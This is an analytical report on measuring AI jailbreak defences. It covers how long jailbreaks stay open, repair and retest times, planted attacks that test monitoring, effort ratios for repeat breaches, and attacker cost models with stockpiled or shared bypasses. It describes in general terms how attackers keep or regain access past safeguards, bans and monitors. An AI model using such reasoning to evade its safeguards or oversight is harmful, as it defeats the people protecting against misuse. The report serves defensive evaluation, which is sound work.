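| Mitigation | When a fix existed and passed internal tests | How long the work waited behind other tasks |
| Deployment | When the fix went live on each product and partner platform | Old versions still running somewhere |
| Retest | When testers tried the jailbreak on the live system and failed | Variants that the testers did not try |

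If a retest shows that the fix works, the window closed when the fix was deployed. Otherwise, the window is still open, regardless of the date the developer logged for the fix.

Confirmation can take a long time because developers and finders may disagree about what counts as a circumvention, as Anthropic and a hacker did over Fable 5. A developer that measures repair time from confirmation can make its repairs look faster by confirming slowly. The log should therefore record the date of every report, including those the developer rejects.

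In June 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". The team should reduce the time a report waits to be read, but the promise sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. A developer can also stop people from using a jailbreak before a repair is ready by taking the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 under government orders.

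### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

Developers tend to underestimate how long jailbreaks keep working because they can measure only the ones they know about. Suppose attackers use ten jailbreaks. The developer finds and repairs six of them after seven days on average, while the other four still work after 90 days without anyone noticing. The average in the developer's log is seven days, but the true average is at least 40 days.

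Even for a known jailbreak, the start of the window may be missing. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, it can trace a jailbreak back only that far. A jailbreak that criminals had used for five months would seem to be a month old. The developer should log such a window as a censored result of "at least 30 days".

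Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report argues that attackers are unlikely to benefit from a private jailbreak for long, because to get weeks of help from one, an attacker would have to find it well before bounty participants, red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. This is plausible if the attacker and these other people search in similar ways, but less convincing if the attacker has an unusual method and may have the jailbreak to themselves for months.

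A developer with two independent ways of finding jailbreaks can estimate how many it has missed, using a method ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose monitoring finds 12 jailbreaks in a year, outsiders report 10, and 4 are on both lists. Monitoring caught 4 of the 10 reported jailbreaks, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all jailbreaks, there were about 12 / 0.4 = 30. The two lists together contain 18, so about 12 went unnoticed. The estimate is probably too low, because jailbreaks that are easy for monitors to notice may also be easy for outsiders to find.

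### Planting attacks to test detection

Planted attacks let a developer measure detection time without having to estimate when the attack began. A tester opens an account that looks ordinary and uses a working jailbreak at a recorded time, without warning the monitoring staff. The developer then measures whether, and how soon, the staff notice.

Suppose testers plant 20 attacks and let each run for up to 30 days. Staff notice 12 within a day and four more within a week, but miss the other four. The estimated chance of detection is 60% within a day and 80% within 30 days. With only 20 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-day figure is 56% to 94%. The developer should publish a curve showing the share of attacks detected over time, as for time to breach, because an average of the 16 known detection times would leave out the four missed attacks, which matter most. To show with 95%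 confidence that it detects at least 90% of such attacks, the developer would need to plant 29 and catch all of them.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it planned to do something similar by running its monitoring classifiers on the systems that bounty participants attack, to assess how well the classifiers identify people who get past the defences. This is an easy way to get known attacks, but bounty participants make many failed attempts before they succeed, and the classifiers may identify them by those failures. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak may have no failed attempts to detect. Some planted attacks should therefore come from testers who receive a working jailbreak and use it sparingly over several weeks.

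In offline tests of GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI found that its monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity ones. The examples were deliberately difficult and included borderline cases from real traffic. A jailbreak works by making the safeguards miss, so if one request gets through, the next one probably will too. The system is therefore likely to miss three cyber requests in a row more often than if misses were independent, in which case it would happen less than 1% of the time. Planted attacks account for this correlation because they use working jailbreaks. They also test whether anyone acts on an alert, which an offline test of the monitor can't do.

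### How quickly developers can build a repair

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers learn to block new jailbreaks quickly instead of relying on a defence that stops every attack. They tested six kinds of jailbreak on three older models, including GPT-4o. For each kind, they took one successful example, had a language model adapt it to other harmful requests, and trained a classifier on the results.

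The classifier reduced the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. When the researchers generated no variations, jailbreaks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average across both sets, compared with 1.3% when they generated the maximum number.

Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it, so they measured the quality of the repair rather than the speed of detection. They also warned that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause substantial harm.

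Anthropic tried the same approach in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It divided them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because a developer always has to use earlier attacks to defend against later ones. But the later attackers had not faced the new classifier, so they could not adapt to it.

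Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but Anthropic warned that deploying it could take days. If the whole repair took three days, the first two steps would take less than 4% of that time. After the repair, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of harmless advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected more harmless training examples to reduce this rate.

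Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. It expected serious public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. Keeping to one day in ten would allow one new jailbreak every 100 days if each remained available for ten days, or one every ten days if each remained available for one day. Jailbreaks will be available for longer than the repair times, though, because they are also available before Anthropic notices them.

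The slower kind of repair can require a redesign. After finding two kinds of attack that got past its classifiers, Anthropic rebuilt them to read questions and answers together. The first rebuilt version used about 50% more computing power than the old system, and the researchers had to develop further techniques to reduce the amount needed (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*).

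### Hours per repair in a working product

The most detailed repair times come from a product that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells to protect other companies' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor automated most of the updating process. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting examples. Software then takes about five hours to write training data, three to check it and six to train a new classifier, 16 hours in total. Some repairs need another eight hours of training. The same work took Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours by hand.

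Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to staff. Some of the threats, such as requests for help with gambling, were much less dangerous than those involving weapons.

The 16 hours begin when staff start confirming a threat, so they exclude the time attackers had already been using it. They also exclude the review before release, which Ming and colleagues say is one of the things now limiting the pace. The software looks for new kinds of harmful request by grouping unusual conversations, and it alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations. That threshold is sensible for a common problem, but someone building a weapon alone might need only a few dozen answers in total.

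*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that its classifier adapts to a new jailbreak after a median of two updates. This counts training steps, not hours, and the count starts only once the system has flagged something, so adaptation depends on detection. When Ming and colleagues tested the system on six new threats for comparison, it never flagged two of them because the requests looked like ordinary traffic. It therefore never adapted to those two, and its exposure window for them had no end.

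OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again, but it hasn't published how long each repair takes. Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI reported on July 9 that it had mitigated everything they found before launch, so none of those repairs can have taken more than 36 days. That figure doesn't measure how soon OpenAI would notice an attack by a criminal, because it covers only jailbreaks that friendly testers found before release.

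### Why a repair needs a retest

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The updates may well have worked, but without a retest the institute could not say whether or when the exposure window closed.

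Configuration problems are a common reason that good defences fail. Schwartau noted that administrators often install well-designed security mechanisms incorrectly, or switch them off for maintenance and forget to switch them back on. Similarly, a new classifier may block a jailbreak in the laboratory but offer no protection in a product that still sends its traffic to the old classifier. Testers should therefore repeat the jailbreak through the products customers use, including those on partner platforms.

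The retest should include new harmful requests as well as those in the original report, since a classifier could learn to recognise the reported wording without blocking the technique. Testers should also send harmless requests, because a developer can stop any jailbreak by blocking nearly everything. The repair passes if the jailbreak's success rate stays below the reliability threshold and legitimate users can still do their work.

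Later changes can reopen an old weakness. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested all the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still covered them. Each test should have a date, since it shows only that the repair worked that day.

### Deadlines in the software industry

Software companies face repair deadlines that AI developers mostly don't. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The team also publishes repair times, which averaged 52 days for flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

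These clocks run from when the maker receives a report to when it releases a fix. They omit the time before anyone found the flaw, as a jailbreak log would, and the time users remain exposed until they install the fix. One reason to expect shorter times from an AI developer is that it can repair a model on its own servers for everyone at once. Another is that some attackers would need less than 90 days. If a weapon takes six weeks of help, a developer that used its full 90 days would give the attacker more than twice the time needed.

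Publishing the details is also more dangerous for a jailbreak, because a novice may be able to paste in a working prompt immediately. A tester could instead publish the date of the report, the severity and whether the developer had repaired the jailbreak by the deadline. Outsiders would then learn how long the developer took without learning the method.

### Banning the attacker

A ban can end an attacker's access long before the developer has repaired the jailbreak. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI escalates it to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to sensitive capabilities or close it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.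 For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests.

Bans work well against attacks that need many answers because every exchange is another chance to catch the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs 24 answers and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each exchange, independently of the others. The attacker has less than a 1% chance of getting all 24 without being caught. If the chance of catching each exchange is only 2%, the attacker succeeds 62% of the time. The developer must also ban attackers quickly, because someone who collects all 24 answers in an hour loses little from a ban the next day.

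Banning an attacker leaves the exposure window open because the jailbreak still works for everyone else, so a developer should log both how long the jailbreak worked for anyone and how long each attacker had access before a ban. It should also record how many harmful answers each attacker received and whether they returned with a new account. Reviewing a banned account's conversations can also shorten the time a jailbreak works for anyone, if the review uncovers one that nobody has reported.

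Red-team results often leave out the protection from account bans, as when OpenAI switched off some enforcement for the UK institute's biosecurity tests. A breach time measured that way doesn't include any delay that bans would cause. Bans also affect innocent people. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool and acknowledges that it may flag valuable defensive work, so a developer should report wrongful bans alongside how quickly it makes correct ones.

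### Models that nobody can repair

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a safer version, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it. The developer can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers, and they can remove its safeguards by training it further. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add classifiers to its own service and repair them, but those classifiers don't protect private copies.

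D + R has no upper limit for these copies, so H can't exceed it. Stolen weights create the same problem, and Anthropic treats a thief's private copy as lacking its special safeguards. A developer also can't assume that nobody will find a jailbreak. Davies reported that the UK institute's red team had succeeded against every system it tested.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't rely on the part of Anthropic's recommendation that allows for quick detection and action against violations. It has to show before release either that the safeguards will hold against people with unlimited time and full control of the model, or that the model would give them little uplift even without safeguards.

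## Repeat exploitability after a repair

When a developer repairs one jailbreak, an attacker can look for another. Whether a safeguard is hard to sustainably circumvent therefore depends on how much effort the next jailbreak takes, as well as on how long the last one worked. If experts need 40 hours to find a first jailbreak but only four to find each replacement, even fast repairs won't keep them out for long.

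### What a repair removes

Repairs differ in how many attacks they block. A wording repair blocks the reported prompt and close copies of it. A family repair blocks the technique, including rewritten versions. A root repair removes the weakness that made the technique work, so other techniques that exploit it stop working too.

Repairs that block only a jailbreak's specific wording are common and easy to get around. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. The underlying methods still produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini.

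Retesting only the reported jailbreak doesn't show whether a repair blocks the whole family of related attacks or just that wording. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of repairing a model after seeing one example of each jailbreak technique. Two of them, a filter that looks for patterns in the text and a retrained classifier, each reduced the success of the same techniques by a factor of more than 15. But the filter lost much more of its effect than the classifier did against altered versions of those techniques.

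Root repairs are easier in ordinary software, where a programmer can often find the faulty code and replace it. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Jailbreaks seldom come from a single faulty line of code. The closest equivalent to a root repair may be Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers to evaluate questions and answers together, which closed a gap that many different prompts could have exploited.

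Published repair figures usually cover only the reported technique. For example, Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier doesn't cover variants someone might write after seeing the repair.

### Measuring how much a repair achieved

A tester can distinguish these repairs with three measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Sign of a weak repair |
|---|---|---|
| Variant survival | Success rate of fresh variants after the repair, divided by their rate before it | Close to 1, although the reported prompt now fails |
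| Effort ratio | Effort of the second breach, divided by effort of the first | Well below 1 |
| Return rate | Share of repaired jailbreaks that work again on a new version | Above 0 |

After the best repair that Peng and colleagues tested, about one fresh variant in 16 (6%) still succeeded. That is a large improvement on average, but at that rate someone who tries 50 variants has a 96% chance of finding at least one that works, assuming the results are independent. The tester should therefore report the best variant and the number tried, along with the average.

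The variants also have to be new to the developer. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, it took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. If a model resists familiar attackers much better than unfamiliar ones, it has probably learned to recognise particular attacks.

The effort ratio is harder to measure because testers learn. Suppose a team takes 40 hours to breach a safeguard. After the repair, the same team needs 10 hours, while a new team of equal skill needs 60. The safeguard is now harder for a newcomer to break, but the experienced team's effort ratio is 0.25. Both results are useful, though the experienced team's is the better guide to the effort a persistent attacker would need.

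Luck can also produce a low ratio. If both breaches are equally hard and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the second has a one in 11 chance of taking at most a tenth as long as the first. With five independent pairs, the chance that the second breaches take at most a tenth as long in total as the first breaches is less than one in 1,000.

Most red-team exercises can't produce a ratio because they stop at the first breach or run too briefly to include a repair. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer that patches its system every 24 hours. In a test, a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request until the next patch. A real attacker could use only a few answers a day, because other work would take up the rest of the day. The proposed solution is to patch every 24 hours or after N successful requests, whichever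 comes first, where N is the most answers an attacker could use in a day. When jailbreaks are rare, the developer can also test patching separately and deliberately include more cases in which testers have found one.

The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.6 comes closest to such a test. OpenAI repaired the system between rounds, but the institute jailbroke it in every round. OpenAI did not publish how long each round took, so outsiders cannot calculate the effort ratio. Still, the repairs evidently did not make the next jailbreak too difficult for experts with inside information.

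### The cost of staying in

These measures make it possible to estimate what sustained access costs. Suppose the first bypass takes an effort C, each bypass works for L days, and a project needs D days of access. The attacker needs about D/L bypasses, rounded up to a whole number n. If each later bypass takes r times as much effort as the first, the total is:

total effort = C × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

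C comes from measurements of time to breach or cost to attack, L comes from the exposure window, and r is the effort ratio. If a bypass takes 40 expert hours and lasts 14 days, an attacker with a 180-day project needs 13 bypasses, since 180/14 is 12.9.

If every bypass takes as long as the first, r is 1 and the total is 13 × 40 = 520 hours. If each later bypass takes a tenth as long, the total is 40 × (1 + 12 × 0.1) = 88 hours. At $100 an hour, the totals are $52,000 and $8,800. Both safeguards have the same time to breach and repair time, so a developer that published only those two figures would hide a nearly sixfold difference in total hours.

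The formula also shows where extra work by the developer would help most. Doubling the effort of the first breach, while replacements still take four hours, raises the total from 88 hours to 128. Halving the life of each bypass to seven days instead raises it to 140, and making every replacement as hard as the first breach raises it to 520. In this example, a developer would gain far more from family and root repairs than from modest improvements in speed.

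Effort is only part of the attacker's problem, because the attacker may also have to wait. Let T be the time needed to find the next bypass, and suppose the search begins when the old one stops working. Each cycle then consists of T days without access and L days with it, so over a long project:

share of time with access = L / (T + L)

An expert who works eight hours a day needs five days for a 40-hour search and half a day for a four-hour one.

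| Life of each bypass | Share of time with access if the next takes 5 days | Share if the next takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 74% | 97% |
| 2 days | 29% | 80% |

Repairing within two days keeps the attacker out most of the time only if replacement bypasses are hard to find. The attacker would need 90 bypasses to get 180 days of access, which is a lot of work even at four hours each (396 hours in total).

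By the same formula, limiting access to one day in ten requires T to be at least nine times L. One day in ten is the stricter end of the range Anthropic gave in 2025 for publicly known universal jailbreaks. If experts working around the clock needed seven hours to find a new bypass after each repair, the developer would have to repair each one within 47 minutes of its first use. No developer has published repair times close to that. Experts with inside access are a harsher test than the public, but if they can break a safeguard again within hours, the developer can't rely on repair speed alone.

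### Stockpiles and shared jailbreaks

Both formulas assume one attacker who has no unused bypasses in reserve. An attacker who searches for the next bypass while the current one still works can avoid gaps in access. With a search time of five days and a bypass life of 14 days, the replacement is ready nine days before the current bypass is repaired, and access is continuous after the first search. The project still takes 520 hours of effort, but it lasts 185 days instead of the 245 needed with searches only after each repair.

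How long an attacker's stockpile of bypasses lasts depends on the kind of repair. A repair that blocks only the wording of one bypass leaves the spares working. Suppose instead that each repair also disables half of the spares because they belong to the same family. An attacker with one bypass in use and 12 in reserve has six left after the first repair and starts using one. The second repair leaves two or three of the other five. At two weeks per bypass, the stockpile lasts for about four bypasses, or eight weeks, instead of six months. Developers therefore have a reason to look for jailbreaks related to each one they receive, even if nobody has used them yet.

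The assumption of a single attacker fails when people share what they find. If five equally skilled people search independently and share the results, the average wait for the next bypass falls from five days to one, assuming a constant chance of success. They then have access 93% of the time instead of 74%, and each does a fifth of the work. But sharing may also shorten the life of a bypass, since more users give the developer more chances to notice it. An attacker who wants a bypass to last therefore has reason to keep it private, which means doing all the work of finding it alone.

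Neither formula includes the risk of being caught while searching. Failed attempts can trigger monitoring, and repairs force the attacker to make more of them. If each search had a 20% chance of revealing the attacker's identity, only about one attacker in 18 would complete 13 searches without being identified. This is a reason to repair frequently even when replacements take little effort to find, provided that someone acts on the alerts.

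### Old jailbreaks in new models

A new model can bring back a weakness that its developer has already repaired. Developers teach refusals through training, and a new model has to learn them again. Some classifiers don't carry over either. OpenAI trains separate classifiers to read each model's internal activity, because the patterns of activity differ between models.

FAR.AI's tests of two versions of Grok, two weeks apart, show that results can be uneven. The candidates an expert chose included ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had similar or higher numbers than Grok 4.3, and random search found more universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 overall. Timm and colleagues allowed Grok 4.5 longer answers, but the earlier limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, so this change can't explain much of the difference.

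The biological result is probably a real improvement, although the judge's high miss rate in that domain means the true figure may be above zero. It looks more like better protection for one subject than a root repair, because fixing a general weakness in handling disguised requests should have helped in the other domains too. The counts for those domains don't show whether the old jailbreaks still work or new ones have replaced them. FAR.AI could provide a return rate by publishing how many of the candidates that broke Grok 4.3 also broke Grok 4.5.

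The same tests can't provide a return rate for Claude or GPT. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so it had none to retest on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. 0DIN found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew of worked on Fable 5 at release, but a return rate would also require knowing how many known jailbreaks it tried and whether Anthropic had repaired them in earlier models.

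OpenAI retested previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, along with systematic variations of established attacks, and none produced a qualifying exploit on a hacking benchmark. Its searches for new techniques did succeed, so the earlier repairs seem to have stopped whole families of attacks while leaving others possible. OpenAI did not say how many old jailbreaks or variations it tried, and the benchmark would not have counted a jailbreak that gave useful help without completing an exploit.

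Individual layers sometimes get worse between versions. In OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, which measures the model without its classifiers, the share of unsafe responses rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0.2% for Astra. Sol also refused far fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.5, so the small loss of safety may have come from making the model more useful. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both results are reasons to retest every layer when the model changes, though neither shows that the complete system became easier to jailbreak.

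A return rate can also rise because the developer now allows requests it used to block. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which is much of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to do in June. A tester who repeated their technique in September might record a successful bypass even though Anthropic now allows the request. The tester should exclude such cases from the return rate but list them separately. If they weren't listed, a developer could improve its score by reclassifying whatever it failed to block as allowed.

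### Whether weaknesses run out

If a safeguard has only a few weaknesses, each repair should make the next weakness harder to find, and the effort ratio will rise above 1. If it has very many, repairs hardly change the effort needed to find another. Security researchers have debated for two decades which of these is true of software.

Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, found no clear evidence that discovering flaws reduced the number left to find. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) did find evidence of this in *Milk or Wine*, a study of 7.5 years of the operating system OpenBSD. Reports of flaws in the code that was there from the start declined, but slowly, and the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

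Narrow repairs are one reason software flaws keep coming. Google's Project Zero reported in 2022 that attackers had been caught using 18 previously unknown flaws in the first half of that year, and that at least nine of them were variants of flaws already patched.

Researchers have also measured how often two people find the same flaw, which affects how long a stockpile of exploits stays useful. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) estimated that a second person independently discovers 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits and put the figure at 5.7% a year. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. *Taking Stock* used public records of heavily examined products such as web browsers, while the owners of a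 private collection have reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find.

At either rate, an attacker with 12 spare jailbreaks would lose at most about one to rediscovery in six months. The rate for jailbreaks may well be higher, since many people attack the same few products using the same published methods, and some have independently arrived at very similar prompts. A developer could estimate this rate from the share of bounty reports that duplicate earlier ones. Many duplicates would suggest that participants are running out of weaknesses they can find, though an attacker with unusual methods might still find others.

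OpenBSD's flaws became rarer in code that stayed the same for years, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement can introduce new weaknesses before testers have found all the old ones. An effort ratio above 1 on one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor. To find out whether jailbreaks are becoming scarcer, a developer would have to have the same experienced team test successive models and record how much effort each new breach takes.

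## A worked standard that combines the measures

Setting a limit for each measure, and stating the attacker and project the limits apply to, turns Anthropic's sentence into a test that a developer can fail. The draft standard below is an illustration. Nobody has adopted it, and its figures are not recommendations.

### The draft

| Item | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Domain | Known kinds of biological weapon |
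| Attacker class | Up to three people with basic scientific training, $30,000 and ordinary accounts |
| Length of the project | 180 days of access to the model |
| Reliability threshold | A jailbreak counts if it succeeds on at least 78 of 103 hidden requests |
| Time to breach | A median of more than 40 hours for experts, shown with 95% confidence |
| Cost to attack | At least $5,000 for the first jailbreak |
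| Exposure window | At most 14 days for any jailbreak |
| Effort ratio | Each later jailbreak takes at least half as much effort as the first |
| Harmless requests blocked | At most 1% of everyday health and biology questions and 20% of advanced ones |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the model, the safeguards or the known attacks change substantially |

The budget comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, in which Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The testers are experts even though the attackers are novices, because a novice can buy or copy what an expert finds.

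The 95% gives "strong case" a definite meaning. It would be enough for five experts to each work for 40 hours and all fail, because there would be at most a 1 in 32 chance of that if the true median were 40 hours or less. The developer could instead hire eight experts and allow one success. It has to choose between these options before the test starts, because otherwise it could keep adding experts until it passed.

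An attacker who needs 180 days of access and loses each jailbreak after 14 has to find 13 of them. If a system only just meets every limit, the formula for sustained access gives a total cost of seven times that of the first jailbreak, or $35,000, which is over the budget. But the attacker could still afford any project of 154 days or less. For a 30-day project to exceed the budget, the first jailbreak would have to cost more than $15,000. A rating therefore has to state the project length it applies to.

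### Two systems that trade places

Suppose two developers apply for the rating, one for a system called Hardwall and the other for a system called Quickfix. Hardwall is difficult to breach, but its developer takes months to notice and repair a jailbreak. Quickfix is easy to breach, but its developer repairs every jailbreak within days. We also assume that an hour of expert work costs $125, including accounts and computing.

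| Measure | Draft limit | Hardwall | Quickfix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to breach | More than 40 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost to attack | At least $5,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| Exposure window | At most 14 days | 90 days | 5 days |
| Effort ratio | At least 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both fail the standard, Hardwall because its exposure window is too long and Quickfix because it is too quick and cheap to breach. Which protects better depends on how long the attacker needs the model.

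| Length of the project | Cost of access to Hardwall | Cost of access to Quickfix |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| 30 days | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| 90 days | $12,500 | $22,500 |
| 180 days | $18,750 | $45,000 |

The costs are equal at 50 days. Hardwall protects better against a week-long hacking campaign, and Quickfix protects better against a six-month weapons project. Ranking them by time to breach alone would put Hardwall first for both.

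A 180-day project would cost an attacker $45,000 at Quickfix, more than at a system that only just passes the draft. Quickfix should still fail, because that figure assumes 36 repairs in a row, each on time. If monitoring misses one private jailbreak, the attacker gets the whole 180 days for $1,250. The same failure at Hardwall would still cost the attacker $12,500. A minimum time to breach protects against failures of detection, which are the failures a developer is least able to measure.

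### From acceptable harm to a time limit

The draft bases its limits on the resources an attacker has. This is better than choosing round numbers, but it doesn't settle how much harm the public should accept. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives a procedure for such decisions. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether this is all sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather or review the evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

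The procedure doesn't include a pass mark. In a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks what thresholds a developer could set for a given level of risk, and offers the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to find out. Google DeepMind also relies on safety cases, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. A case can rest on the model's lack of dangerous abilities, but if the model has them, the case has to rest on the safeguards.

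Clymer and colleagues begin with red-teamers who try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards. Bans would interrupt the test, so instead of banning red-teamers, the system notifies them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the penalty.

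The curves then go into a model of risk:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers attackers willing to spend different amounts of time. Experts estimate all three quantities using tests of what the model can do. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model at all. The printed formula for the risk with no model contains the success rate for an unprotected model, apparently by mistake. Safeguards reduce the chance of success by using up the attacker's time.

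To see how this produces a threshold, suppose that ten people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Each has a 1% chance of success without the model and 5% with an unprotected one, so the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. If society will accept an increase of at most 0.05, each attempt can have at most a 1.5% chance of success. If an attacker reaches 1.5% after 50 days of unrestricted work with the model, the safeguards must take up the attacker's other 50 days, which is 400 hours at eight hours a day.

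Fifty days of access require four jailbreaks of 14 days each, which take an expert 100 hours in total at the draft standard's limits. The draft is therefore strict enough to pass a test based on harm only if a novice needs at least four times as long as an expert. That seems likely for novices who search alone, but nobody has measured it.

### Where the argument is weakest

Copying is a bigger problem than the missing multiplier, because a novice who finds a working jailbreak on a forum spends minutes rather than hundreds of hours. Clymer and colleagues address this by letting red-teamers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on these markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. This works for jailbreaks that are sold openly, but not for those that circulate among people who trust each other.

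The argument also requires red-teamers to be more competent, on average, than individual novices. When attackers share what they find, the luckiest attacker's result matters more than the average attacker's. If a system just meets the draft's median of 40 hours and the hourly chance of success is constant, 20 attackers working separately with the testers' skill have a 75% chance of at least one breach within four hours.

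Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent and assume that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. But a jailbreak that makes the news could help every current attacker at once and attract new ones, so their simulation probably understates how quickly risk rises after a serious breach. With the simulation's example settings, risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears. The developer allows itself one month to respond, which leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak. They call the one-month period arbitrary. They also concede that it is too slow for harms that take only days, and leave such threats as an open question.

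The estimates of attempts and damage are the hardest to defend because they rest on expert judgement about very rare events. Anthropic made this objection in 2025, and Clymer and colleagues themselves describe a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". In the invented example, 20 attempts a year instead of 10 would double the added risk and turn a pass into a failure. Making every guess pessimistic would not fully solve the problem, because developers have a reason to ignore a model whose results are always alarming.

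A developer that doesn't know the true number of attempts can still use the model by publishing the highest number for which its safeguards would be adequate, which is ten a year in the example. Intelligence agencies and outside experts could then dispute that figure. With a purely qualitative argument, they would first have to work out which assumption the conclusion depended on.

### The cost of refusing too much

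A system that refuses every request would meet all the draft's security limits, so the draft also limits how many harmless requests a system may block. The same system would meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which Timm and colleagues define only by resistance to jailbreaks.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 shows how large this effect can be. Anthropic gave its cyber classifiers a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, where the margin is the band of probably harmless requests that are blocked anyway. Anthropic accepted that this would frustrate users in exchange for a margin that can absorb weak jailbreaks, as it argued the margin had done with the Amazon technique.

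In biology the company went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked, because the alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to delay the release by weeks or months. An August 7 update reduced the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research.

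Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, about three weeks before the update, and found no universal biological jailbreak. The system they attacked blocked nearly the whole subject. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, and it may be just as hard to jailbreak. But the July result is not evidence that it is, and a rating based on that result should have lapsed in August.

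We also can't tell from the 85% reduction whether Fable 5 would meet the draft's limits, because the share of harmless questions blocked could have fallen from 90% to 13.5% or from 10% to 1.5%. A standard needs the rate itself, measured on a fixed set of questions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, similarly recommends that developers publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts. In 2025, one repair to Anthropic's classifier raised the false-positive rate for advanced biology from 17.9% to 21.5%, which would have exceeded the draft's 20% limit.

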